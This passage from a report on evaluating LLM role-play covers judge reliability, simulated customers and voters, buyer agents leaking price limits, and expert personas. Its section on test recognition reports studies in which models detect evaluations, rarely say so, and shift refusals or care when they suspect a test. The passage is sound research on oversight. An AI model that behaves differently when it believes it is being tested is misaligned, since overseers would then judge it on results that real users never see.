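Later results vary widely. *From Facts to Insights* (2026) reports correlations of 0.82 and 0.84 between GPT-5.1's scores and those of two people, close to the 0.88 between the two people. *From Memory to Behavior* (2026), which tested imitations of social media influencers, reports a correlation of only 0.56 between human and LLM scores. So a judge that works well for one kind of role needs to be checked again for another.

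The level of agreement also depends on how it is measured. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that their judge's ratings of dialogue on a five-point scale were within one point of a person's 94% of the time, but identical only 64% of the time. Being within one point is a lenient standard, since a judge that gave every reply a 4 would meet it whenever a person gave a 3, 4 or 5.

Some judges may also favour the assistant persona. *JudgeProfile* (2026) includes a case in which a user greets Obi-Wan Kenobi, the Jedi master from *Star Wars*. One reply is in character, and in the other the model says it is an AI called Obi. Of seven people, six preferred the reply in character and one had no preference, but 12 of 21 LLM judges preferred the AI persona's reply. This is a single case, and the user hadn't explicitly asked for role-play, but a judge with this preference might reward Ms Novak's agent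 for sounding like an assistant, which is one of the faults the developer is trying to find.

### Why most of a judge's flags can be false

A judge that usually agrees with people can still be misleading when failures are rare. The judge in the echoing study agreed with human reviewers on 91% of a sample. If a judge is right about 91% of conversations that failed and 91% of those that didn't, and 5% of an agent's conversations fail, then about 65% of the conversations it flags as failures did not fail.

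Of 10,000 conversations, 500 fail, and the judge flags 455 of them. It also flags 855 (9%) of the 9,500 that pass. In total it flags 1,310 conversations, about 13%, and about two thirds of those flags are false.

Testing the judge on a balanced sample won't show how many of its flags will be wrong in real use. With 500 failed and 500 good conversations, it would flag 455 of the failed ones and 45 of the good ones, so 91% of its flags would be correct. In real use, its error rates are the same, but a larger share of its flags are wrong because a much larger share of the conversations are good.

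A single agreement figure also doesn't show which kinds of mistakes the judge makes. On a balanced sample, a judge that catches 99% of failures and passes 83% of good conversations scores 91%. A judge that catches 83% of failures and passes 99% of good conversations gets the same score. Where 5% of conversations fail, about three quarters of the first judge's flags are false, compared with about a fifth of the second's. The developer needs both rates, and enough failed and good conversations to estimate them.

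*PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates for judges of personal assistants. In one scenario, a user who had insisted on an online-only option later says a hybrid one is fine, so an assistant that still searches only for online options is using outdated information. The judges had to decide whether each reply used the user's history correctly and, if not, whether it gave information too much or too little weight. Two people judged the same replies in 100 scenarios, each with one right and one wrong reply.

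The last two columns of the table apply the measured rates to 1,000 replies, of which 50 are wrong.

| Judge | Errors correctly identified | Right replies flagged | Errors identified, out of 50 | False alarms, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 68% | 26% | 34 | 247 |
| GLM-5 | 58% | 9% | 29 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% | 11% | 28 | 105 |
| Qwen3-32B | 29% | 1% | 15 | 10 |
| People (average) | 76% | 5.5% | 38 | 52 |

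Kimi identifies more than twice as many errors as Qwen but raises about 25 times as many false alarms. Even the people would raise more false alarms than correct ones, which is a reason to have more than one person review important cases.

Liu and colleagues found that judges chose the right reply 89% of the time when they saw it beside the wrong one, but gave it the higher score in only 63% of pairs when they scored each reply separately. Side-by-side comparison is useful for choosing between two versions of an agent, but a judge that monitors real conversations has only one reply to assess.

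If the developer only wants to know how often the agent fails, the judge's errors are partly correctable. Let f be the share of conversations the judge flags, s the share of failures it catches and a the share of good conversations it wrongly flags. The true failure rate is then

p = (f − a) / (s − a).

In the example above, this gives (13.1% − 9%) / (91% − 9%) = 5%. But the estimate is sensitive to a. If the judge wrongly flags 7% of good conversations instead of 9%, the same 13.1% implies a failure rate of 7.3%, and if it wrongly flags 11%, the failure rate is 2.6%. The formula gives only the overall rate, so people have to review the flagged conversations to identify which ones failed, along with a random sample of the others to find failures that the judge missed.

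When a test stops at the first error, longer stories are more likely to end on a false alarm. If an auditor had a 1% chance of raising a false alarm on each turn, it would end 63% of flawless stories within 100 turns. Ma and colleagues reduced this risk by having the auditor confirm each conflict before ending the story. Experts who reviewed 100 results for GPT-4o-mini disputed four.

### When a model recognises a test

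Whether a conversation is real or a test is part of its state, and a capable model may work it out. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell the difference, using 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, including ordinary chats and coding sessions. A model read each transcript and answered up to five questions about whether it came from a test. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well for one sometimes worked poorly for another.

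Each result is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. The newest model did best within each of the three proprietary families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The style of the replies in the transcripts may explain some of this. In a separate experiment on real conversations, every model Li and colleagues tried was less likely to suspect a test when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the replies.

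The experiment measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it considers the possibility unprompted. A model's not mentioning a test is poor evidence that it hasn't noticed one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility on its own in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

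Recognising a test can change what a model does, but the size of the effect varies. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work in which adding or removing reasoning about tests had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers.

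A model's behavior may also depend on which kind of test it suspects. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) compared models' responses after they wrote a sentence about being tested with their responses when the researchers cut that sentence. Models refused about four percentage points more often after a sentence about a safety test, but a sentence about a test of ability made no clear difference. The two groups of responses weren't perfectly matched, so the four-point figure is only a rough estimate.

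Li and colleagues point out that recognizing a test could bias an agent's results in either direction. If Ms Novak's agent suspects a test, it might check the cancellation terms more carefully than usual, or it might book a non-refundable room because it infers that no real guest will lose money. A pass rate is therefore evidence about conversations that look like the test, and the developer can't assume that real performance will be worse or better by some fixed amount.

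The developer can make the test resemble real use by basing it on past bookings and removing obvious signs that it is a test, such as a hotel called "Test Hotel". After each run, the developer can ask the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether it thinks the conversation was a test. If the agent does much better in the conversations it identifies as tests, the overall pass rate may overstate how well it would do in real use, though those conversations might just be easier. The safest further check is a limited trial with real guests, who must confirm each booking the agent proposes.

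## Using simulated people to test products or predict opinion

A trial with real guests is slow, expensive and impossible to repeat exactly. If the Linden changes its booking agent every week, it can't recruit hundreds of travellers each time to check whether the new version is better. It can instead collect a thousand conversations overnight by having an LLM play the travellers. Its marketing staff might also ask simulated guests whether they would pay €10 more for free cancellation.

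*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes product teams that use simulated people to choose features, marketers who test messages on them, and analysts who use them to estimate public reaction to a policy. Political campaigns are also interested, and *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) discusses focus groups of hundreds or thousands of simulated voters. All these decisions would normally rest on what real people said or did, so it matters how simulated people differ from real ones.

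### 451 people and 31 simulators

The most thorough comparison of simulated and real customers in customer service is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It uses τ-bench, a test in which an agent changes flight bookings or handles shop orders while an LLM plays the customer. A program then checks whether the agent left the database in the right state. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. They had 451 people in the United States play the customers in 165 tasks, with three people for each task, and then had 31 LLMs play the same customers.

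The results form an index with six equally weighted parts. The table compares people with DeepSeek-V3.1, the best simulator.

| Part of the index | What it compares | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness and variety of messages | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information | How much detail the customer gives, and how early | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | Doubt, certainty, questions and objections | 74.5 | 88.0 |
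| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations and changes of approach | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Outcomes | How often the agent succeeds, on easy and hard tasks | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | Scores the customer gives the agent afterwards | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Whole index | Average of the six | 76.0 | 92.7 |

People don't score 100 because their scores come from comparing one group of people with another. The realistic ceiling is therefore about 93.

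The first four parts rest on counts of features in the customer's messages. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

For example, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. This gives a score of 100 × 2 / 30, or about 7. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages and people were polite in 15% of theirs, which gives a score of 48.

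This formula heavily penalizes mismatches in rare behavior. If people accuse the agent of something in 1% of messages and a simulator never does, the simulator scores 0 on that feature, the same as if people did it in half their messages. Small differences in the index therefore mean little. But the best simulator fell short of people on all six parts, and far short on style and ratings.

Simulators rated the agent more generously than people did. GPT-5.1, whose ratings were fairly typical, overrated the agent's human-likeness by 55% of the scale and its overall performance by 18%. The results of the program that checks the database also differed from people's opinions. People considered 71% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as passes to be failures or only partial successes. Since they couldn't see the database, some of them may have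 been satisfied with a wrong result.

### How an easy customer changes the result

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, and reached 77.8% with the most favourable ones.

In one task, for example, a customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name and postcode. The human customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", the agent failed to find the account, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the customer, gave the same details in full sentences, confirmed exactly what it wanted, and finished in three turns. Simulated customers are also patient. According to *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), the one in τ-bench ends the conversation only when it has met its goal, however slow the agent is.

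Simulated customers who are too easy to deal with do harm mainly when they help some agents more than others. For example, suppose 90% of simulated customers give all their details at once, but only 45% of real ones do.

| | Success when the details come at once | Success when they come gradually | Simulated customers | Real customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 80% | 50% | 77.0% | 63.5% |
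| Second agent | 75% | 70% | 74.5% | 72.3% |

The first agent scores 2.5 points higher than the second in the simulated test but would score almost 9 points lower with real customers. The second agent is better at asking for missing information, which it rarely needs to do with the simulated customers. Differences of this size are plausible because models do much worse when a request arrives in pieces, even when the simulated user never objects.

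### Why a stronger model can be a worse customer

A newer model may not solve the problem. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the far more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 61.7. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, slightly below the small Claude 3 Haiku. Only OpenAI's models became reliably better simulators as they became more capable, with scores rising from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1.

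The likely reason is that the models were trained as assistants, which prepares them poorly to play a customer who is vague, forgets an order number or loses patience. Still, a simulator needs some ability. Four small models trained specifically to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2, and the agent did worse with them than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions. One model sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

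Asking for more realistic behavior didn't help much. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But its share of messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and it showed no more frustration. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

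Training on human behavior looks more promising. *OdysSim* (2026) tested a model trained this way on the same 165 tasks, and its reactions scored 93.2, almost the same as people's. In *MIMESIS* (2026), a trained model with 9 billion parameters scored 94.0 for resembling human users on another test, compared with 80.6 for the much larger Claude Opus 5. More realistic simulated customers may also lower agents' scores. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) cites work in which assistants scored substantially lower when tested with user models trained on real conversations.

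A simulator that resembles people more closely is not necessarily more useful, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 on the index by Zhou and colleagues, but the agent's success rates with it differed from the rates with people no more than the rates for different groups of people differed from each other. DeepSeek-V3.1 talked much more like a person, but the agent's success rates with it were further from the human rates. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) therefore adds a separate test of whether a simulator ranks agents in the right order.

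### Which customers the simulators represent

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested an older agent, GPT-4o, on 115 shop tasks from τ-bench, changing only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched simulators between two versions of an agent could therefore mistake a difference of about 9 points for progress.

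For the comparison with people, they chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty. GPT-4o played the customer five times in each task, and they then picked three tasks the agent never completed, three it completed once, and so on up to three it completed all five times. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each did four of the tasks.

The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with participants in the United States, compared with 50% with simulated customers on the same 18 tasks, which were chosen to produce that average. The 67% to 76% figures above cover all the tasks, so they aren't comparable. The overall gap was only about 5 points because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On tasks the agent never completed with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of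 the time with people.

To keep such errors from cancelling, Seshadri and colleagues calculate a calibration error,

E = Σᵢ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|,

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with human and simulated customers at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. For participants in the United States, E was 15.1 points.

Part of the error on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers chose them. An agent that can complete a task 20% of the time will still fail all five runs about a third of the time, so some tasks at the 0% level weren't impossible. This is unlikely to explain the whole 31-point gap, and it doesn't explain the gap at the 60% level.

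The table shows how the results differed between groups of speakers.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
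| Kenya, 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The gap in success between speakers of the two American dialects remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. A test with the usual simulator would not have revealed that the agent serves one group much worse. The differences between countries are less certain because the countries' success rates didn't differ significantly, and with about 40 people per group, chance alone would produce a calibration error of roughly 7 points even for a perfect simulator.

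Simulated customers can also mislead a developer about what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers and 24% of those with people. The failures with people were usually caused by the customer's own mistake or misunderstanding, which a good agent might have caught.

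The two customer-service studies agree that simulated customers are too polite, that the agent's success rate depends on who plays the customer, and that simulation alone can't show how an agent will do with people. They disagree about the size and direction of the error. Zhou and colleagues found that most simulators made the agent look better, by as much as 14 points, whereas Seshadri and colleagues found errors in both directions that left only a small average gap. The studies used different agents and tasks, and Zhou and colleagues kept only conversations in which an LLM judge rated the person's role-playing as good, which probably removed some careless customers. Prompting also worked less well for Zhou and colleagues than for Seshadri and colleagues, who reduced the error for some of the worst-represented groups by telling simulated customers to be less polite.

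In both studies, people acted out an assigned problem with none of their own money at stake. Real customers might be more careful or angrier.

The gap between real and simulated users can also be small when the user has little to do. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), a robot looks for an object and can ask the user which one they mean. It succeeded in 27 of 50 tasks with a real person and 29 of 50 with a simulated one, although the person's answers averaged 4 words and the simulator's averaged 30. Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a difference of 10 or 15 percentage points.

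### Would people trust the answer?

Developers may also want to predict how people will use an agent's advice. In an experiment called Rel-A.I., 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and decided whether to rely on the rest or look the answer up. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) repeated the experiment with LLMs in place of the people.

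The most accurate model, Mistral Small, was off by 22.5 percentage points on average. On college maths questions, people relied on a confident answer 90% of the time and on an unsure one 15% of the time. For Mistral Small, the figures were 43% and 14%. A developer using the model to decide whether the agent should admit uncertainty would learn that doing so makes people more cautious, but would greatly underestimate the effect.

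The models were even less useful for predicting smaller effects, such as people relying on the AI slightly more in maths than in law. Mistral Small's estimates of such differences between subject areas were off by 8.3 points on average, while assuming no differences would have been off by only 4.6.

Wang and Hu tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so a frontier model might do better. They also had to guess which wording went with which question, because the original study published only average rates.

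### Meetings without misunderstandings

In a simulated conversation among several people, excessive cooperation can change how the whole meeting goes. Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, took 300 excerpts from real business, academic and government meetings and public debates. Models read the conversation up to a certain point and wrote the next 30 turns. The paper's test, CoCoEval, compares those turns with what people actually said by counting ten kinds of lapse, including misunderstandings, interruptions, evasive answers and needless repetition. An LLM judge also rates each conversation from 1 to 10.

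| Who wrote the 30 turns | Consistency | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4.1, told to include lapses as often as people do | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.1, told the same | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1, trained on human meetings | 5.3 | 5.7 |

The models' meetings were far too smooth unless the prompt mentioned lapses, and then GPT-4.1 produced far too many. The trained model's meetings were less like people's than the nearly matching scores in the last row suggest. The model had learned to repeat itself, and one of its meetings consists largely of participants telling each other "Exactly" and "That's right." GPT-5.1's scores also come fairly close to people's, but in one of its meetings participants kept misunderstanding the same point after the professor had corrected them.

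The judge is imprecise about individual lapses. In a sample of 1,080 turns, it flagged unclear intentions in 42, while human annotators flagged about 10 on average. The broad contrast is more reliable because the same judge scored every conversation, and its overall ratings matched human ratings about as well as human ratings matched each other. A difficult meeting will probably go less smoothly than a rehearsal with simulated colleagues.

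### From silicon samples to simulated polls

Researchers started replacing survey respondents with language models before chatbots were common. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 short first-person descriptions of Americans with different backgrounds and had it answer as each of them. They called this silicon sampling. They also coined the term algorithmic fidelity for how well a model reproduces the attitudes of different groups, and found good evidence of it for US politics.

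Chen and colleagues tested the idea on 10 questions from a survey of Americans and 16 from a survey of values in 63 countries. Four models received a person's age, sex, education and similar details and predicted that person's answers. The researchers compared these predictions with those from a simple lookup table, which gives the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics.

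No model beat the table. On the American questions, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best models tied with it. On the international questions, the table was right about 39% of the time, and the models between 17% and 28%. However, the table needs real survey data, which a company may not have for a new question.

The models did much better at predicting how a whole population would answer, especially when they gave a probability for each option instead of choosing one. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) suggests why. In one test, a model correctly stated that 70% of answers should be A and 30% B, but answered A all 200 times it was asked for a single answer.

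A simulation can be accurate overall and still make large errors about groups. Chen and colleagues measure these errors with η², the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains. It is 0 if knowing the group doesn't help predict a person's answer and 1 if the group determines the answer. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers.

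Always choosing the most likely answer would be enough to exaggerate group differences. If 60% of one group and 40% of another support a proposal, a model that always gives the majority answer reports 100% and 0% support. However, models also exaggerated the differences when they gave probabilities, so this can't be the only cause. Larger models did not do better.

These errors would affect a marketing decision. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave single answers, it typically showed differences between groups that were more than twice as large as the real ones. It picked the wrong group as the most extreme in half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. The 72% figure may overstate the problem, because picking the wrong group matters little if the real groups hardly differ. The models also answered for only about 100 people per question, and a survey of 100 real people would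 sometimes pick the wrong group too. Invented divisions are more worrying. On one question about the role of government, real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points, while the simulated people differed by 74.

Other recent tests had similar results. The Pew Research Center report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) concluded that surveys of "digital twins" estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that samples from GPT-5.4 still differed meaningfully from human ones.

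Simulated polls can be checked against election results. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that simulated polls missed the margin in 14 races by 8.3 points, while averages of real polls missed it by 6.4. Fourteen races is a small sample, and Verasight has an interest in this result because it sells surveys of real people. Still, a forecast is easier to judge than a measurement of opinion, a distinction that Recht's *Frontiers in Making up People* (2026) applies to polls. An election forecast can be judged by whether it turns out to be right, even if nobody interviewed voters to make it.

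### Simulations built from interviews

Simulations do considerably better when the model knows more than a person's demographics. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys, played games for money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again, which measured how consistent their answers were.

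| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with demographic details | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| A smaller model trained on other participants' answers, with the same information | 75.2% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

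With demographics alone, the model was again hardly better than always guessing the most common answer. With both the interview and survey answers, it closed about two thirds of the gap between that result and how consistently people repeated their own answers. The model didn't see the answers it had to predict, and the researchers removed questions that overlapped too closely with the interview. A fifth of the interview worked almost as well as all of it, at 67.1%, so a developer may not need to interview each person for two hours.

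The additional information also roughly halved most of the distortions Park and colleagues measured, including exaggerated links between attitudes and ideology. It didn't help in the games, where participants decided how to share money or whether to trust a partner. Simulated players stayed closer to the choice that earns the most than real players did, and predicting that everyone would make the average choice was at least as accurate as the simulation. This gives a hotel reason to be careful with simulated answers about what guests would pay.

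In the experiments, simulations that used the interviews and surveys ranked the five effects almost correctly, with a correlation of 0.92, but typically made them 4.9 times too large. The number of participants a study needs is proportional to 1/d², where d is the size of the effect, so a study planned around an effect 4.9 times too large will have about one twenty-fourth of the participants it needs. Five experiments are too few to show that simulations will rank other effects this accurately.

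Simulated rankings also matched people's fairly well in product research. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method that the company PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive. The method has a model describe its reaction to a product in words, then converts the words into a rating, instead of asking the model for a number directly. Across 57 surveys of personal-care products with 9,300 human responses, the method reproduced people's ranking of what they would buy about 90% as reliably as a repeat survey of people. However, the surveys measured what people said they would buy, not what they bought, and covered only familiar kinds of product.

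### What to ask simulators and what to ask people

A simulator can support a comparison if its errors affect both sides about equally. That is plausible for two toothpastes or two wordings of the same offer, but not for two agents that handle vague customers differently, or for two groups of people, since models exaggerate the differences between groups. Any figure that the decision depends on directly, such as a success rate, a price or the size of an effect, has to come from real people.

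| Decision at the Linden | What simulated guests can do | What needs real people |
|---|---|---|
| Find faults in the booking agent | Produce many conversations, in which staff can confirm each fault | How often each fault occurs in practice |
| Choose between two agents | Give a first ranking, if several different simulators agree | Confirming the ranking on some of the same tasks |
| Promise a success rate | Very little | The rate itself, for each main group of guests |
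| Choose among 20 new offers | Reduce them to a shortlist | Choosing from the shortlist, preferably through real bookings |
| Decide which guests to target | Suggest groups to ask about | Whether the groups really differ, and by how much |

The part of the evaluation done with people can be fairly small. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard ones. If the developer uses some of the human conversations to improve the simulator, the simulator has to be tested on different ones.

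The closer two agents' success rates are, the more human conversations it takes to tell which agent is better. If both succeed about 60% of the time, their measured rates can easily differ by 14 points by chance after 100 conversations each, and by 6 points after 500. A check with 100 guests per agent could therefore catch a serious reversal but couldn't confirm a lead of 3 points. If the difference is that small, the Linden could reasonably choose the cheaper agent.

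## Relying on role-playing agents to negotiate, advise and decide

If simulated guests mislead the Linden, it can still check with real guests before it changes anything. People who act directly on an agent's output have less opportunity to check it. Ms Novak pays the price her agent accepts, and a manager who asks a model for expert advice may follow it the same afternoon.

### What a buyer's agent gives away

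A customer can give a shopping agent a budget, such as Ms Novak's €140, or a description, such as a graduate student who needs headphones for the library. In an experiment in *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), descriptions revealed far more than confidential budgets did, even though a description includes no spending limit that the agent could disclose.

Alavi and Nozari wrote six descriptions of people who wanted headphones, from a student on a tight budget to a serious audiophile, and privately assigned each a maximum price between $50 and $500. A buyer's agent received one description, with no dollar figure, and talked to a seller's agent for up to four turns. Other buyer's agents received only a budget, with instructions to keep it strictly confidential. A separate model then read each conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay. This model had no price list,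 but the seller usually quoted prices. Claude Haiku 4.5 played every part, and the researchers ran each combination of price level and instruction 60 times.

Alavi and Nozari used two variations to test where the information came from. In one, they rewrote the descriptions without financial words such as "budget" or "afford". In the other, they kept the original conversations but had a model remove the buyer's occupation, possessions and circumstances before the estimate.

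| Assigned maximum | Estimate from a description | No financial words in the description | Identity removed from the conversation | Estimate from a confidential budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $142 | $91 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $130 | $112 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $171 | $173 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $215 | $241 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $236 | $366 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $520 | $486 | $222 |
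| Slope | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.21 |

The slope is the average rise in the estimate for each extra dollar in the assigned maximum. A slope of 1 means the estimates rise in step with the maximum, and a slope of 0 means the conversations contain no information about it. A buyer with a secret budget of $500 looked much like one with $200, whereas estimates from the audiophile's conversations were within $10 of the target on average.

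### Why playing the part well revealed the price

The student's agent asked whether it made sense to go from $50 to $90 for a better pair. The audiophile's agent asked about technical details and didn't object to a pair at $399.99. Both agents shopped sensibly for their customers, and the estimating model cited this kind of behavior as its evidence. A budget alone is little guide to how a customer shops, so Alavi and Nozari expected agents given only a budget to ask similar general questions whatever the amount.

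They call this role coherence, and they call the resulting disclosure "preference leakage". In preference leakage, the buyer's agent uses only information that belongs to its role, unlike a character that repeats a remark it couldn't have heard.

No real customer set these maximum prices, so the slope of 1.00 shows only that a model placed each invented customer at about the price the researchers had in mind. Real people who fit the same description may be willing to pay very different amounts. When Alavi and Nozari wrote two more customer descriptions for the $300 level, the average estimates were $290 for an investment analyst and $480 for an audio engineer.

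The experiment shows that a seller who wanted to charge each customer as much as possible would have useful information, but not that anyone paid too much. The seller's agent had fixed prices, could give at most a 10% discount and had instructions not to push expensive products.

### Whether a better prompt would help

Alavi and Nozari argue that no prompt can stop this leak. An instruction to keep a secret rules out particular statements, but here the information lies in the whole pattern of questions and reactions. They point out that the slope was still 0.93 after a model had removed the buyer's identity.

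That is good evidence against relying on a filter that removes personal details, but weaker evidence about prompts. The agents with a budget were told to keep it secret, while the agents with a description were not told to hide anything, so the two groups differed in more than one way. Nobody tested an agent that had both a description and instructions to conceal what its customer would pay. The filter was also designed to keep the buyer's reactions to prices, and one filtered opening still asked for something "reasonably priced". An agent told to ask the same questions no matter how much money its customer has might leak much less.

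The remedies that Alavi and Nozari propose change how people delegate, and they haven't tested any of them:

- An intermediary turns the description into a generic request before the negotiating agent sees it.
- The system presents a different persona in each session.
- A service pools many buyers, so that no seller can link a conversation to a person.

All of these give up some personalisation. Pooling looks weakest where prices are negotiable, because a seller can base its price on the conversation without knowing whose agent it is talking to. The intermediary suits a hotel booking well. Ms Novak's personal assistant may know her job, her employer and where she usually stays, but the agent that talks to the Linden needs only the date, the room, breakfast, free cancellation and the €140 limit.

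Ms Novak couldn't detect a leak by looking only at her own booking. Her agent would report a completed deal within her limit, and as the echoing experiments showed, agents can complete deals on poor terms. A company that runs many such agents has a better chance. Suppose three guests with limits of €130, €140 and €150 book identical rooms for the same night and pay €128, €138 and €148. Each pays €2 less than their limit, so guests with higher limits pay more for the same room. Either the hotel is inferring the limits, or the agents stop bargaining as soon as an offer falls below the limit, and both cost guests money. To find out which is happening, the company can send agents with the same request and the same limit but different descriptions of the customer, and compare the hotel's opening offers after a few questions.

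### Asking a model to answer as an expert

Suppose the Linden's manager tells a model that it is an experienced hotel revenue manager and asks whether to raise prices in March. The role adds no booking data, so any benefit must come from how the model uses what it already has. The role could change the answer's tone, how well it follows instructions, and whether it is correct, but experiments suggest that these don't improve together.

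In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested expert personas of different lengths on six models, several of them small. They measured knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. To measure safety, they gave the models the role of a safety monitor and tried to trick them into giving harmful answers.

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 1,140 open questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. The model answered with no role, with a one-line role such as "You are an expert economist", and with a fuller role that another model chose from 38 to suit the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which prompt produced them.

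| What they measured | No role | Short role | Fuller role | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 71.6% | 68.0% | 66.3% | Hu and colleagues |
| Accuracy of open answers | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 | Xiao and colleagues |
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 | Xiao and colleagues |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 | Xiao and colleagues |
| Refusals of attempts to trick the model | 53.2% | 62.1% | 70.9% | Hu and colleagues |

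**Correctness.** Neither study found that expert roles made answers more accurate overall, and the roles somewhat lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions. In one example from Hu and colleagues, a small Mistral model was asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3. Without a role, it correctly answered 35/36. As a maths expert, it counted nine outcomes below 3, when there is only one. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona shifts a model towards following instructions and away from recalling what it learned in pretraining. Longer personas lowered accuracy more, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

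Roles often helped on instruction-following tasks. A long persona raised scores by 0.65 points out of 10 for extracting information from a text and by 0.60 for science questions, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain in science to a more structured format that the LLM judge preferred, not to new facts. Someone who saw only the judge's score could easily conclude that the science itself had improved.

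Xiao and colleagues found that answers given in a role were longer and had more caveats and specialist terms. The judge rated them deeper but less clear, so the overall averages hardly differed, at 4.39 without a role and 4.38 with the fuller role.

### When an expert role is worth using

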